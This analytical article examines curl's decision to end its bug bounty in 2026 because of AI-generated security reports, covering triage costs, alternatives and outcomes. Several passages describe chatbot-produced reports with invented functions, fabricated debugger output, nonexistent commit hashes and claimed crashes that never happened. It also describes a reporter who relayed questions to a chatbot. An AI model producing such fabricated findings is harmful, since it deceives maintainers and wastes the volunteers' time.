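Non-cash rewards also complicate the case for ending the bounty. Suppose that public credit for a flaw is worth 100 USD to a reporter. With the 2,500 USD bounty as well, a five-minute report breaks even at a 0.16 percent chance of success. Without the bounty, it needs a 4.2 percent chance, or about one in 24, which should discourage most gamblers. A quick report with better odds would still be worth submitting, but a careful reporter who spends ten hours on a flaw could no longer break even, because the work costs 500 USD and success brings only 100 USD.

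Skilled reporters would continue only if they valued the credit more, enjoyed the search, had an employer who paid for their time, or could use AI to find real flaws faster. Six weeks after the payments ended, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, wrote that curl was still getting plenty of security reports and that no reporter had mentioned the missing reward.

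## What does it cost the curl team to check a false report?

When reporters do not check their own claims, the curl security team has to check them. In July 2025 Stenberg published a list of 21 AI slop reports. He later admitted wasting far too much time on number 15, the HTTP/3 report. The team made that report public, so outsiders can see what the reporter claimed and how the claim proved false.

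### Anatomy of a slop report

HTTP/3 lets a program and a server run several transfers, called streams, over a single connection. On 4 May 2025 a HackerOne user, evilginx (2025), in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, claimed that a malicious server could crash curl 8.13.0 by making two streams depend on each other. At worst, the attacker could run their own code on the user's machine. evilginx rated the risk as high and gave instructions for reproducing the attack:

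1. Download aioquic, a Python library for building HTTP/3 servers, and apply a patch that lets a server create the circular dependency.
2. Start the server and connect to it with curl.
3. The server opens dozens of streams and fills each with 65,535 copies of the letter A.
4. It makes stream 3 depend on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3, then sends a last message to trigger the bug.
5. curl crashes in a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame.

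The debugger output seemed to confirm the crash. It showed that a register, one of the small slots where a processor keeps the values it is working on, held the code for the letter A repeated eight times. In a real attack, this would be strong evidence that data from the server had overwritten memory that curl needs for itself.

Purdy (2025) reports in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities* that the team ran into trouble at the first step because the patch did not fit the latest version of aioquic. The team asked for a new patch, but the reporter never sent one. Instead, the reporter answered a question nobody had asked, "What is a Cyclic Dependency?", and explained how to apply a patch.

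Harry Sintonen, the bounty's most successful finder, said that the reporter, when challenged about code that did not exist, referred to older or newer versions of the software and cited commit hashes that did not exist either. Commit hashes are the codes that identify each change in a project's history.

In his FOSDEM slides, Stenberg listed the findings under the heading "LIES". The list includes the invented function and debugger session, made-up register contents, and a crash that never happened.

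Purdy wrote that the curl developers closed the report, but Gooding (2025) wrote in *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports* that the reporter closed it as "Not Applicable", which would have avoided any loss of reputation.

Some smaller clues are easy to see in hindsight. The patch labels two versions of a file 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a. The version-control tool git computes such labels from a file's contents, and these look too regular to be genuine. A comment in the server program gives the number of streams as 100, but the code below it opens only 50. The debugger output is headed "Expected Output", which fits a prediction better than a record of an actual run.

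### Why can't the team reject such a report at a glance?

Stenberg has a long list of signs that an AI tool wrote a report. The text is very polite, in perfect English, full of bullet points and too long, and the title is capitalized like a headline. One reporter accidentally left in the part of the prompt that said "and make it sound alarming".

Signs of AI writing in a report don't show whether the flaw is real. In his January 2024 post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg pointed out that people who are not fluent in English may use AI to describe a genuine finding. He saw nothing wrong with that, so the team still had to test a report's claims about the code.

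Confirming that a function doesn't exist can take some work. The function name in the HTTP/3 report begins with "ngtcp2", which is a separate library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so searching curl's own code would not have settled whether the function existed. Someone had to search the library too, and then had other versions to check when the reporter started citing them.

Other false reports point to code that does exist. By November 2025, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, a list Stenberg posted as bagder, had grown to 36 reports, five of which mention strcpy in their titles. This standard function in C, the language curl is written in, copies text without checking whether it fits in the space provided. It is harmless if earlier code has ensured that the text fits. To reject such a report, someone has to trace where the text comes from and confirm that it can never be too long.

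In one example, number 2 on the list, a reporter claimed in December 2023 that curl could write past the end of its memory when handling WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. The report was neat and detailed, with a proposed fix, and the reporter had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Within nineteen minutes, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the flaw. He asked exactly where the overflow would happen, got a series of answers that made no sense, and closed the report that afternoon.

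The first report on the list had taken much less time, although it sounded just as alarming. Its sender claimed that details of a serious unpublished flaw had leaked onto the internet, but also mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Stenberg concluded from the two cases that "better crap is worse", because a more convincing false report takes longer to reject. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* describes the same change across the industry, where the hard part of triage used to be spotting obviously flawed reports and is now finding out whether a well-structured one describes a real vulnerability.

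Some false reports were hard to reject even before chatbots became common. In *This busy-loop is not a security issue*, Stenberg (2022) counted 129 reports over two years, 112 of which did not describe a vulnerability. The team could dismiss most of those fairly quickly, but many were "far from easy" to decide, and some reporters disputed the decision.

Sintonen thought some organisations pay bounties to avoid this work. He took the HackerOne page for evilginx as a sign that other projects had rewarded similar reports, and he argued that a bounty can cost less than an expert's time. In his view, the reporter had miscalculated by choosing curl, because its team knew the code too well.

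### How many hours does a report take?

In July 2025 Stenberg said that he encourages his colleagues to back up his assessments so that the team decides each case correctly. Every report therefore takes three or four people perhaps 30 minutes each, and sometimes up to three hours.

By this estimate, a report takes between 1.5 person-hours (three people for half an hour each) and 12 person-hours (four people for three hours each). The eight reports the team had just received in one week would have taken between 12 and 96 person-hours. The table applies the same estimate to other periods for which Stenberg said how many reports arrived.

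| Period | Reports | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average week, first half of 2025 | 2 | 3–24 |
| One week in May 2025, obvious AI slop only | 4 | 6–48 |
| One week in July 2025 | 8 | 12–96 |
| Average week, around September 2025 | 3–4 | 4.5–48 |
| Sixteen hours in January 2026 | 7 | 10.5–84 |
| 1 to 16 January 2026 | 20 | 30–240 |

The high figures are unlikely, because they are based on the assumption that every report took as long to check as the worst ones. Stenberg wrote in August 2025 that recent submissions ranged from "brainless entries" to complicated reports that took a lot of time. The following month, he wrote that the team quickly dismissed most reports, although this stage could last from hours to several days. Some of that time would have been spent waiting for reporters to answer.

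But even the low figures matter to people with little time. Stenberg said that he could waste three hours and still have time for other work on curl, but his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project, so one slow report could take up all of that time.

Suppose that each of the six colleagues had three hours, or 18 hours in total, and that Stenberg worked on every report with two or three of them. The eight July reports would then have taken between 8 and 72 of the colleagues' hours, which is between almost half and four times the time they had for curl that week.

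As the confirmed rate fell, the team also had to spend more time to find each real vulnerability. When one report in six was genuine, it spent between 9 and 72 person-hours checking reports for every vulnerability it confirmed. When one in 20 was genuine, it spent between 30 and 240, even if the average report took no longer to check than before.

Stenberg's estimate covers all reports, valid or not. In a weekly email, Stenberg (2025) wrote that curl had received 69 reports in 2025 by early August. The team had marked 31 of them as neither a bug nor a vulnerability, and at his rates those 31 would have taken between 47 and 372 person-hours. Another 18 described ordinary bugs, so the work on them was not wasted.

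Companies that can pay for triage have a similar problem. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells tools for finding software flaws. An AI scan of a large business application cost 315 USD and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent 30 minutes on each, checking them all would cost 128,000 USD, or about 72 USD an hour. At that rate, checking the eight reports curl received in one week would have cost between about 860 and 6,900 USD, none of which the reporters had to pay.

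### Are the people who check the reports volunteers?

Some of the curl team are volunteers, but Stenberg works on curl full time and earns a salary from wolfSSL, an encryption software company. In *Rock-solid curl*, Stenberg (2024) wrote that he had worked under this arrangement since 2019. wolfSSL sells support for curl, including custom features, bug fixes and optional round-the-clock help.

Some of the other maintainers can earn money from curl too. Since 2024, customers have been able to pay for Rock-solid curl, a service offering special releases that receive security fixes for five years. Its website offers support "from Daniel Stenberg and team" and names curl maintainers as the people who look after the releases. Stenberg wrote that the customers help fund the project by making it possible to pay developers.

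Stenberg's FOSDEM slides list only "one full-time employee" among the 1,400 people who had written code for curl. In September 2025, the other six members of the security team were Max Dymond, Stefan Eissing, Dan Fandrich, James Fuller, Daniel Gustafsson and Viktor Szakats. Stenberg said they did not work full time on curl, so they had to fit security reports around other commitments.

Reports arrive without warning, and the team treats them as urgent. On average, someone responded to a new report within an hour. Security work also comes before almost everything else in the project, so a false report can delay fixing a bug that affects many users.

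The bounty did not pay for checking false reports either. The project received its share of a reward only when the reported flaw was real, no matter how long the team spent checking.

### Seven reports in sixteen hours

At the start of the week when Stenberg proposed ending the bounty, the curl team received seven reports in sixteen hours, or about one every two and a quarter hours. If each needed three or four people, new reports were arriving before the team could reasonably finish the old ones. In his email of 16 January, Stenberg wrote that dealing with them "took a good while".

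The curl team received twenty reports in the first sixteen days of the year, or almost nine a week, more than four times the average for the first half of 2025.

None of the seven reports described a vulnerability, but some described real bugs, so the team got something for its effort. Those bugs would have taken the team less work to handle if the reporters had posted them on curl's public bug tracker, where any developer could have helped and nobody would have had to respond within the hour. The reporters instead sent them to a private channel that only seven people could read.

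A real bug can also be harder to classify than an invented one. The team can close a report once it finds that the function described does not exist. If the bug is real, the team still has to decide whether it is a vulnerability. Those decisions took up even more of its time later in 2026, when accurate reports arrived in large numbers.

### The mental toll

Besides spending person-hours, the team bears what Stenberg called the "emotional toll" of dealing with "mind-numbing stupidities". His FOSDEM slides list effects on the team's "sleep, life and mental health". Looking back in October 2026, he wrote of "the burnout of saying 'This isn't real' many times a day".

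Part of the frustration came from talking to people who did not understand their own reports. Stenberg said at FOSDEM that when he asked a reporter a question, he typically got an apology, an admission of a misunderstanding and then more text, because the person was copying his questions into a chatbot and pasting back the answers. He described this as talking to "a proxy for a bot", which he said never ends well.

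He compared the reports to a DDoS attack, which floods a server with so much traffic that it cannot serve its real users. He first made the comparison in May 2025, partly as a warning about the future. That same week, he said that AI reports were "not drowning us" yet, but that the trend did not look good.

Stenberg gave no figures for the toll, and his descriptions may not apply equally to all seven members. But he had a practical reason to worry about it as well as a personal one, because a tired team that expects false reports may reject a real one.

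### Why did code contributions cause less trouble?

In his October 2026 slides, Stenberg noted that he had not seen the same flood of AI-generated pull requests, even though people can use AI to write code for curl as easily as security reports.

One likely reason is that bad code is easier to reject. When someone opens a pull request, about 200 automated jobs test it before a human needs to look. They build curl for different systems and with different options, run its tests, and search for common mistakes. If someone had opened a pull request that used the function from the HTTP/3 report, curl would not have built, and they would have seen the error without the team's help.

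Security reports have no such filter because the automated jobs cannot test a written claim. Anyone can write that curl crashes in a certain function, and the report looks the same whether or not the function exists. A maintainer has to read it, look for the code and try to reproduce the crash.

Automated tests cannot show whether a new feature is a good idea or whether a correct change is worth maintaining for years, so a reviewer still has to decide. But by then the reviewer knows that the code builds and passes the existing tests.

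The tests also cannot be the whole explanation. Ordinary bug reports are written claims too, and no automated filter checks them, yet Stenberg had not seen a flood of those either. They bring no reward, since curl has never paid a bounty for an ordinary bug, and finding one does not lead to a CVE with the finder's name on it.

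## What else could curl have done?

Before he ended the rewards, Stenberg had tried bans, public ridicule and a question about AI use on the submission form. Others suggested charging for reports. Bounty programmes elsewhere screened reporters, limited their submissions, or demanded better proof.

### An entry fee or a refundable deposit

In July 2025 Stenberg discussed charging reporters a deposit for each report and refunding it if the report was sound. In the break-even formula, a lost deposit is a penalty for rejection. The table uses the same illustrative figures as before, a 2,500 USD reward and a reporter who values an hour at 50 USD.

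| Deposit (USD) | Break-even chance, five minutes with a chatbot | Break-even chance, ten hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17% (1 in 600) | 20% |
| 50 | 2.1% (1 in 47) | 22% |
| 130 | 5.1% (1 in 20) | 24% |
| 620 | 20% (1 in 5) | 36% |

A 50 USD deposit raises the chance of success needed to break even almost thirteenfold for the five-minute report but hardly changes it for the careful one. Deterring a reporter whose chances matched curl's recent average of about one in 20 would have taken a larger deposit, about 130 USD. Someone who wrongly believes their report is valid also expects to get the deposit back, although having to pay first might make them check.

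Stenberg agreed that a fee would probably slow bad reporters down, but he thought it "rather hostile" for a project that tries to be as open as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money, and he said that "managing money is painful". curl would have had to take payments from many countries, send refunds and deal with chargebacks, since a reporter who lost a deposit and felt cheated could have asked their bank or card company to reverse the payment.

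A deposit could also shut out honest reporters. Someone who comes across a flaw at work may not care enough to pay to report it, and the flaw would then stay in curl. The same deposit must also be a heavier burden in some places than in others. Joshua Rogers told Elektroniktidningen that a reward worth no more than a lunch in Sweden can be "massive" to someone in a poor region.

A reader commenting on an article about Stenberg's FOSDEM talk suggested charging 10 USD per report and paying 20 USD for each real bug. Even a report that took five minutes would then have needed a 71 percent chance of success to be worth sending. But 20 USD would not pay a professional for half an hour's work, so the bounty would have been too small to reward professional research. The fees could have become the "cash cow" the reader thought they might be only if people had kept sending bad reports, and in that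 case the fee would have failed to protect the team's time.

### Thresholds, limits and proof

Node.js tried screening reporters by their record. After receiving more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, it began to require a score of at least 1.0 on HackerOne's Signal, which measures a reporter's record, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). The project exempted newcomers until 19 February. Since then, they have had to contact the people who handle security releases through Slack.

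A threshold without an exemption would have blocked many of curl's careless reporters, but also anyone whose first report was real. Slack gives such people another way to report, but it adds a step for them and another channel for the team to watch.

A minimum account age would have had a similar drawback. It would have slowed down a banned user who needed a new account, unless they had opened a few in advance, but an honest newcomer with an urgent finding would have had to wait just as long.

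Apple limits the number of reports instead. In June 2026 it introduced a cap on submissions and a 30-day cooling-off period, and researchers who want to send more must ask for a higher quota, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Apple can also pause a researcher's open reports for 180 days after repeated unvalidated AI-generated submissions. The cap can hold back valid reports too. Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, reached its limit with a valid Mac flaw still to report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*.

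A cap on reports per account works against people who each send many reports. Stenberg faced a seemingly endless supply of new people, so a cap would probably have saved his team little work.

In March 2026, the team behind Google's reward programme for open-source software announced that "we will now require higher-quality proof" for some reports, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). One accepted form of proof was reproducing the bug in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source code. But by early October, a surge of invalid, AI-generated submissions had led Google to stop accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026)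 describes the stop as temporary.

Requiring proof saves the most time when a machine can check that proof. The HTTP/3 report to curl included a demonstration and debugger output, but people still had to work out that both were worthless.

### Could the platform have done the checking?

Stenberg wanted HackerOne to give projects "more tools and knobs to tweak". Michiel Prins, a HackerOne co-founder, told The Stack that programmes could deal with AI-generated reports without abolishing rewards. He conceded that this might be harder for open-source projects because of their open principles and limited resources.

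One of HackerOne's own responses is AI-assisted triage, which it includes in a version of its platform that qualifying open-source projects can use for free (HackerOne, 2026). How much work this saves depends on how well the AI recognises false reports. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted most of the invalid reports and rejected some valid ones. Newer models may do better, but a project that lets software reject reports will still sometimes miss a real flaw.

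Human triage by a platform does not fully solve the problem either. The security company Sophos runs its bounty, which offers up to 80,000 USD, through an outside platform, but still considers filtering out duplicates and false positives a real burden. Sophos' *bug bounties in the mythos era* says AI has made that problem dramatically worse. The platforms are also under strain. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

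An outside reviewer could have dismissed reports about curl's website or functions that do not exist. But rejecting a false claim about real code, such as a report that calls a harmless use of strcpy a vulnerability, requires someone who can follow the data through curl. The people best able to do that were already on the security team.

### Declarations, bans and ridicule

The curl project tried compulsory disclosure. Stenberg said at FOSDEM that he had added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and after that nobody did. Even honest answers would have done little to separate good reports from bad ones, because some of the best reports also came from people who used AI.

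Bans failed because people could return under new names. Stenberg said public shaming worked somewhat, but not well enough to stop the reports. He kept both measures when he ended the cash rewards. In a statement quoted by It's FOSS, he said ridicule required balance but was one of the better ways to teach people never to report a problem they don't understand and can't reproduce. He believed he had the right to be angry at people who did so anyway and to make fun of them.

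The threat of public ridicule may discourage a conscientious beginner but have little effect on a careless stranger. Suppose the beginner reports under their own name and would pay 500 USD to avoid being mocked. With a 2,500 USD reward and ten hours of work, the threat raises the chance of success they need to break even from 20 to 33 percent. For someone using a throwaway alias, that figure hardly changes.

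Stenberg aimed his mockery at people who had not done the work, so a beginner who can reproduce a problem should have little to fear, but beginners may not know that. They also cannot be sure the team will agree that a bug is a vulnerability, since even experienced developers argue about this. Nobody can count the reports that people were too nervous to send, so nobody knows how much this has harmed curl.

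A project can publish bad reports for others to learn from without shaming the people who sent them. Apache Logging Services' *Security* warns reporters that the team may publish invalid reports, but promises not to reveal who sent them unless the sender asks. curl would have lost little by doing the same, since readers can't recognise someone from an alias.

### Would professional researchers leave?

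The main objection to dropping the cash was that skilled researchers might spend their time elsewhere. Stenberg hoped that the most valued ones would stay, and Rogers gave a reason to think they might. He told Elektroniktidningen that even curl's maximum reward of 10,000 USD is not a lot of money for someone capable of finding a critical flaw in curl. If so, such people had other reasons for looking, which would remain without the reward. But his remark about poorer regions suggests an exception. Skilled researchers who live there may have relied on the money, so curl was probably more likely to lose them than those in rich countries.

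GitHub kept high rewards for proven researchers while cutting its public rewards by at least half from 27 July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw now earns a fixed 10,000 USD in the public programme, down from 20,000 to 30,000 USD or more. GitHub told researchers that better submissions would earn more, and those it invites to a separate tier can earn at least 30,000 USD for a critical flaw.

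The alternative best suited to curl's record would have been an invitation-only bounty. By inviting the five people who had found most of the rewarded flaws, curl could have kept paying its best reporters without offering strangers a reward for speculative reports. Newcomers would have had to prove themselves without pay, and the team would have had to decide whom to invite. curl would also have needed either its own donors or the consent of the Internet Bug Bounty, whose rules let anyone credited in a project's advisory with finding a flaw claim a reward.

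### What other programmes decided

The closest parallel to curl is Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. It offered rewards on YesWeHack, another bounty platform, with money from the Sovereign Tech Resilience programme. Like curl, Log4j advertised a top prize that nobody had won. It offered up to 10,000 euros, but the highest reward it had paid was 1,750 euros.

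Its maintainers planned to close the bounty by the end of February 2026 if a last adjustment failed. *Addressing AI-slop in security reports* (ppkarwasz, 2026) gives the numbers that led to this plan. The programme received 32 reports in the 17 months to November 2025, then 17 in December, 20 in January and 13 in February. Perhaps one in twenty described a real problem, even a minor one.

The Log4j maintainer Piotr Karwasz proposed sorting reports quickly into "serious" and "questionable" and letting the questionable ones wait, for months if necessary. He would spend no more than a fifth of his Log4j time on them. This limits the time lost to false reports, even if their number doesn't fall. curl could have done the same, but a quick sort might delay a clumsy report of a real flaw and prioritize a polished report of an invented one.

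Log4j kept its bounty, and the Apache Logging Services security page still referred to the programme in November 2026. In *Lessons from Log4Shell*, Karwasz later counted 140 reports and ten CVEs since July 2024, so the 108 reports after November 2025 led to about seven more CVEs, or one for every 15 reports. Log4j kept getting useful findings for its sponsor's money, but its few active maintainers had to read far more reports to get them.

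The Apache Software Foundation, Log4j's parent organisation, made a different decision and stopped accepting reports from huntr.com, a platform that pays for flaws in other people's software. It explained in *huntr.com discontinued* that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Most reports through its ordinary, unpaid channel also involved AI by then, but those from huntr.com seemed especially sloppy. Although this is an impression rather than a count, it compares paid and unpaid reports to the same organisation and supports Stenberg's view that money attracts the worst reports.

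Several other organisations stopped paying:

- Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its rewards in April 2026 because of what Computing quotes as a "massive increase of low-quality reports". It hoped to bring them back. heise online's *Due to AI* describes it as the latest of a growing number of projects to stop paying.
- TYPO3 (2026), a project that makes software for managing websites, said in May that it would continue a narrower bounty. It later ended the public programme at once because the year's budget was gone. Finders still receive credit and CVEs.
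- ZCG, which funds work on the cryptocurrency Zcash, closed its bounty and said it could not encourage a "disclosure lottery". Even flawed reports had taken its engineers away from fixing problems.

Good reports can overwhelm a team too. The team behind Keycloak, a free program that manages logins, paused its new EU-sponsored bounty after receiving "a lot of good submissions" (Schwartz, 2026, *Keycloak's Bug Bounty Program on YesWeHack*).

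The most important decision for curl came from its former funder, the Internet Bug Bounty. On 27 March 2026, eight weeks after curl's bounty ended, HackerOne stopped accepting new claims to the fund but continued to review and pay those it had already received. HackerOne said AI had sped up the discovery of flaws, upsetting the balance between discovery and open-source projects' capacity to fix them. False reports could not have drained the fund directly, because it paid only for confirmed flaws.

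In May, a HackerOne spokesperson said the fund was still paused but did not directly answer whether AI-generated reports had played a part (Blizine, 2026). Node.js had kept its rewards when curl dropped them, but it had no budget of its own to replace the money, so it stopped paying too, as it announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. If curl had kept its bounty in January, it would have had to find new donors by the end of March or stop paying then.

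## Did ending the payments stop the false reports?

By late April 2026, less than three months after the bounty closed, AI slop was no longer a problem for curl, but the number of reports had climbed back to its January level and was still rising. Ending the payments probably helped reduce false reports. But curl also changed platforms twice in those months, and AI tools became much better at finding real flaws, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from ending the payments.

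### Did other paying projects have the same problem?

Stenberg knew in January that money could not be the whole explanation. For his announcement on daniel.haxx.se, he got figures from HackerOne comparing curl with other open-source projects that also paid bounties on the platform. Over the previous four quarters, reports to curl had risen sharply, while reports to the rest of the group, which included Ruby, Node.js and Rails, had mostly stayed flat or fallen slightly.

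If a reward were enough to cause a flood of reports, these projects should have had one too. Node.js is the best comparison because the project says it had belonged to the Internet Bug Bounty since 2016. Its reporters used the same platform as curl's and could claim money from the same fund. Stenberg still suspected that money was a big part of the explanation, but left the question of why curl suffered more than others to "further speculation and research".

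Curl's programming language or its fame may have made it a more tempting target. C may make it easy for a chatbot to invent a frightening memory error, but Ruby's main interpreter is also written in C. Node.js and Rails are well known too. Nobody has tested either explanation.

The comparison also quickly became outdated. Node.js received about seven reports a week during its surge between mid-December and mid-January, and the project said that low-quality reports had already been increasing for years. Log4j had a similar jump in December. A surge that began so late in the year at one project would barely show in quarterly figures for a whole group. curl may therefore have been an early case rather than a unique one, although the reward does not explain why the surge reached curl first.

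### What happened after the bounty closed?

On 1 February curl stopped paying rewards and began taking reports through GitHub instead of HackerOne. Reports soon became less frequent, but Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that AI slop had already turned up in the new inbox. The GitHub period lasted less than a month and brought eight reports, one of them a real vulnerability, according to *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*. That is about two a week, the same as in the first half of 2025 and roughly a quarter of January's rate.

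In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the flood of false reports had "dried out substantially", but he doubted that the missing reward was the only reason. The move to GitHub might have helped, or the people he called "sloptimists" might not have found the new place to submit reports yet. If they hadn't, going back to HackerOne could bring them back.

curl did go back at the end of February, and new reports arrived at once. To Stenberg it felt as if they had been waiting for the HackerOne inbox to reopen. There was still no reward, so at least part of the February lull probably came from the change of platform.

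AI slop did not return in its old quantities. In mid-March Stenberg said only that it "*may* have dropped" (*[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*). A week later he reported that obvious slop was still less frequent than before the payments ended (*[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026*). At the start of April Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that the slop tsunami had become a "plain security report tsunami", that many of the reports were really good, and that he was spending hours a day on them.

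On April 18, 2026, curl was receiving a new report every 20 hours on average (*[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*). On April 22, Stenberg wrote that 15 to 16 percent of reports were turning out to be vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024 and more than three times that of 2025. In late May, he wrote in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024.

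| Period | Reward | Platform | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 January | Yes | HackerOne | 9 a week | Below 5% since the start of 2025 | 30–70% of recent reports |
| February | No | GitHub | 2 a week | 1 of 8 | Some |
| One week in mid-March | No | HackerOne | 6 | 2 of 6 still open, the rest rejected | Less than before February |
| Mid-April | No | HackerOne | 8 a week | 15–16% | No longer a problem |
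| Late May | No | HackerOne | More than 7 a week | No figure | No figure |
| First week of August | No | HackerOne | 7 | 1 of 7 by the end of the week | One case the following week |

Reports arrived unevenly. Just after Stenberg had described the avalanche of reports to his readers, several days passed without one, and in *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026* he wondered whether there was some truth in the jokes blaming higher prices for AI tools. The team accepted no reports in July. It feared a backlog when it reopened in August, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, according to *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

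AI slop never disappeared completely. In *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, Stenberg described a researcher the project had banned, whose AI tool seemed to have grossly misled him. But in October Stenberg wrote that such reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. The project had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, and he believed all of them had involved AI to some extent.

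### Fewer inventions, but just as many reports

Stenberg had wanted to reduce the team's workload as well as the number of false claims. Ending the payments had no lasting effect on the workload. The content of the reports had changed by April, but the team was still receiving about eight a week, almost as many as the nine a week in January.

A much larger share of reports now described real problems. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43 percent of the reports curl received during most of 2026 described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, compared with 19 percent over the bounty's first five and a half years. Including vulnerabilities, close to 60 percent of reports identified something worth fixing, up from about 35 percent.

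The other 40 percent or so described neither a vulnerability nor a bug. At April's rate, that would be three or four reports a week, compared with about one a week under the bounty up to October 2024. The estimate is rough, because it combines a confirmed rate from the spring with an average for much of the year. It suggests, though, that curl was still getting plenty of mistaken reports and that the mistakes had become more ordinary. In *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, for example, Stenberg wrote that several recent reports came down to unclear documentation, so the people who sent them had probably at least looked at the real program.

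### Was it the money, the platform or the tools?

The platform is the easiest of the three to rule out as a lasting cause. curl used GitHub for less than a month, and when it returned to HackerOne, the number of reports recovered but the slop mostly did not return. If HackerOne had attracted the slop, it should have come back too.

Ending the payments fits the timing better. Slop was common in January, the reward ended on 1 February, and slop was rarer by mid-March. The announcement also received a lot of press coverage, so potential submitters had a good chance of hearing that curl no longer paid and that Stenberg mocked people who sent him AI slop. Months of mockery had not stopped the reports before, but far more people now knew about it.

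However, the missing reward cannot explain why so many good reports appeared. In February, Stenberg estimated that 30 to 70 percent of recent reports were AI slop. If curl had lost only that share of January's reports, three to six a week would have remained. There were about eight a week in April, so about two to six additional reports a week came from people who could not expect payment.

Better tools are the obvious explanation for these, and the one Stenberg gave, writing as bagder (2026). The improvement had also begun while curl was still paying, when good and bad AI reports were arriving under the same reward. In one December week, all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools, and Stenberg counted two clear cases of AI slop among six new reports.

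Better tools could also have reduced the false reports directly. Someone who asks an AI tool for a flaw in curl without understanding the answer will submit whatever the tool produces, whether the bug is real or invented. If the tool gets better at finding real bugs, the same person can start sending useful reports without being any more careful.

#### The evidence from other projects

If the tools were responsible, projects that had not changed their rewards should have seen the same improvement. Stenberg asked about this on Mastodon in April, and people from more than twenty projects told him they were also getting more reports of fairly high quality. His list includes the Linux kernel, Python, Wireshark, Firefox and Ruby.

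Some of these projects had paid for reports before. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has long run its own bounty, and Ruby was one of the paying projects in HackerOne's comparison. But Stenberg did not record which projects still offered money in April, and the Internet Bug Bounty had stopped taking new claims two weeks before he reported the result. He also called the poll unscientific, since it reached only people who happened to see his question. The poll is good evidence that the new wave of accurate reports had little to do with curl's decision. It is much weaker evidence about slop, because a project can receive more good reports and more bad ones at the same time.

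Programmes that were still paying for reports provide better evidence about AI slop, and several still received a lot of it. In April, Nextcloud was getting so much that it suspended its rewards. Heise online reported this in the same article as Stenberg's news that curl no longer had the problem. Google's open-source programme was still struggling with slop in October, when Stenberg was telling people that curl's had gone. These cases suggest that better tools were not enough to end AI slop everywhere.

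That comparison favours Stenberg's theory, but it is not a fair test. Nextcloud makes a different kind of software, and Google's programme covered many projects, some of which may be easier to make false claims about. Keycloak also offered money, but the submissions that overwhelmed it were good, so rewards do not always bring slop. Unpaid projects can also receive slop, as the member of Stenberg's FOSDEM audience with the 600 percent increase had found.

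Most plausibly, better tools brought the good reports and the lack of a reward helped keep out the bad ones. Nobody can now test how much the reward mattered, because curl would have had to keep paying through the spring with the same platform and the same new tools.

### Did the valid reports dry up?

Stenberg had hoped that people would still report real flaws without pay, and they reported more than ever. The table lists the CVEs the project published with each release in 2026.

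| Release | Date | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| 8.18.0 | January | 6 |
| 8.19.0 | 11 March | 4 |
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 8 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 10 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 24 |
| 8.24.0 | Due 9 December | 19 pending |

The January figure follows from Stenberg's remark in late May that twelve pending CVEs would bring the year's total to thirty. In *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*, he counted 45 published, one fewer than the table suggests. The October release added 24, according to *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, and 19 were pending as of *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*. If the project publishes all of them, the year's total will be 88 or 89. In November, *Actual curl rewrites in rust* counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities, which fits this total because the count includes flaws that were still awaiting publication.

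Stenberg repeatedly raised his forecast of how many CVEs curl would publish in 2026, from about 50 in April to 55 by late May and more than 70 by mid-June. He wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that curl would publish more CVEs in six months than in the previous three years combined.

Excluding the six from January, the project will have published 83 CVEs in the ten months or so since the bounty closed, compared with the 87 vulnerabilities it confirmed in the almost seven years the bounty ran. The team may have received reports of a few of the flaws published in March while it was still paying, but this hardly affects the comparison.

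The figures do not prove that the reward had been useless. When finding a flaw took days of skilled work, some people may have done it only for the money. By the spring of 2026, an AI tool could do much of that work. The totals also do not show whether any of the bounty's best finders left, since reports from new people would have replaced theirs. Still, bounty hunters could have found some of the flaws at any time while the bounty ran. One of the 18 published in June dated from March 2001, according to *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*.

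#### A serious flaw, reported for nothing

Most of the new findings were minor. Until the autumn, every vulnerability since October 2023 had been rated LOW or MEDIUM, so a sceptic could have argued that unpaid reporters were sending curl only flaws that would have earned small rewards.

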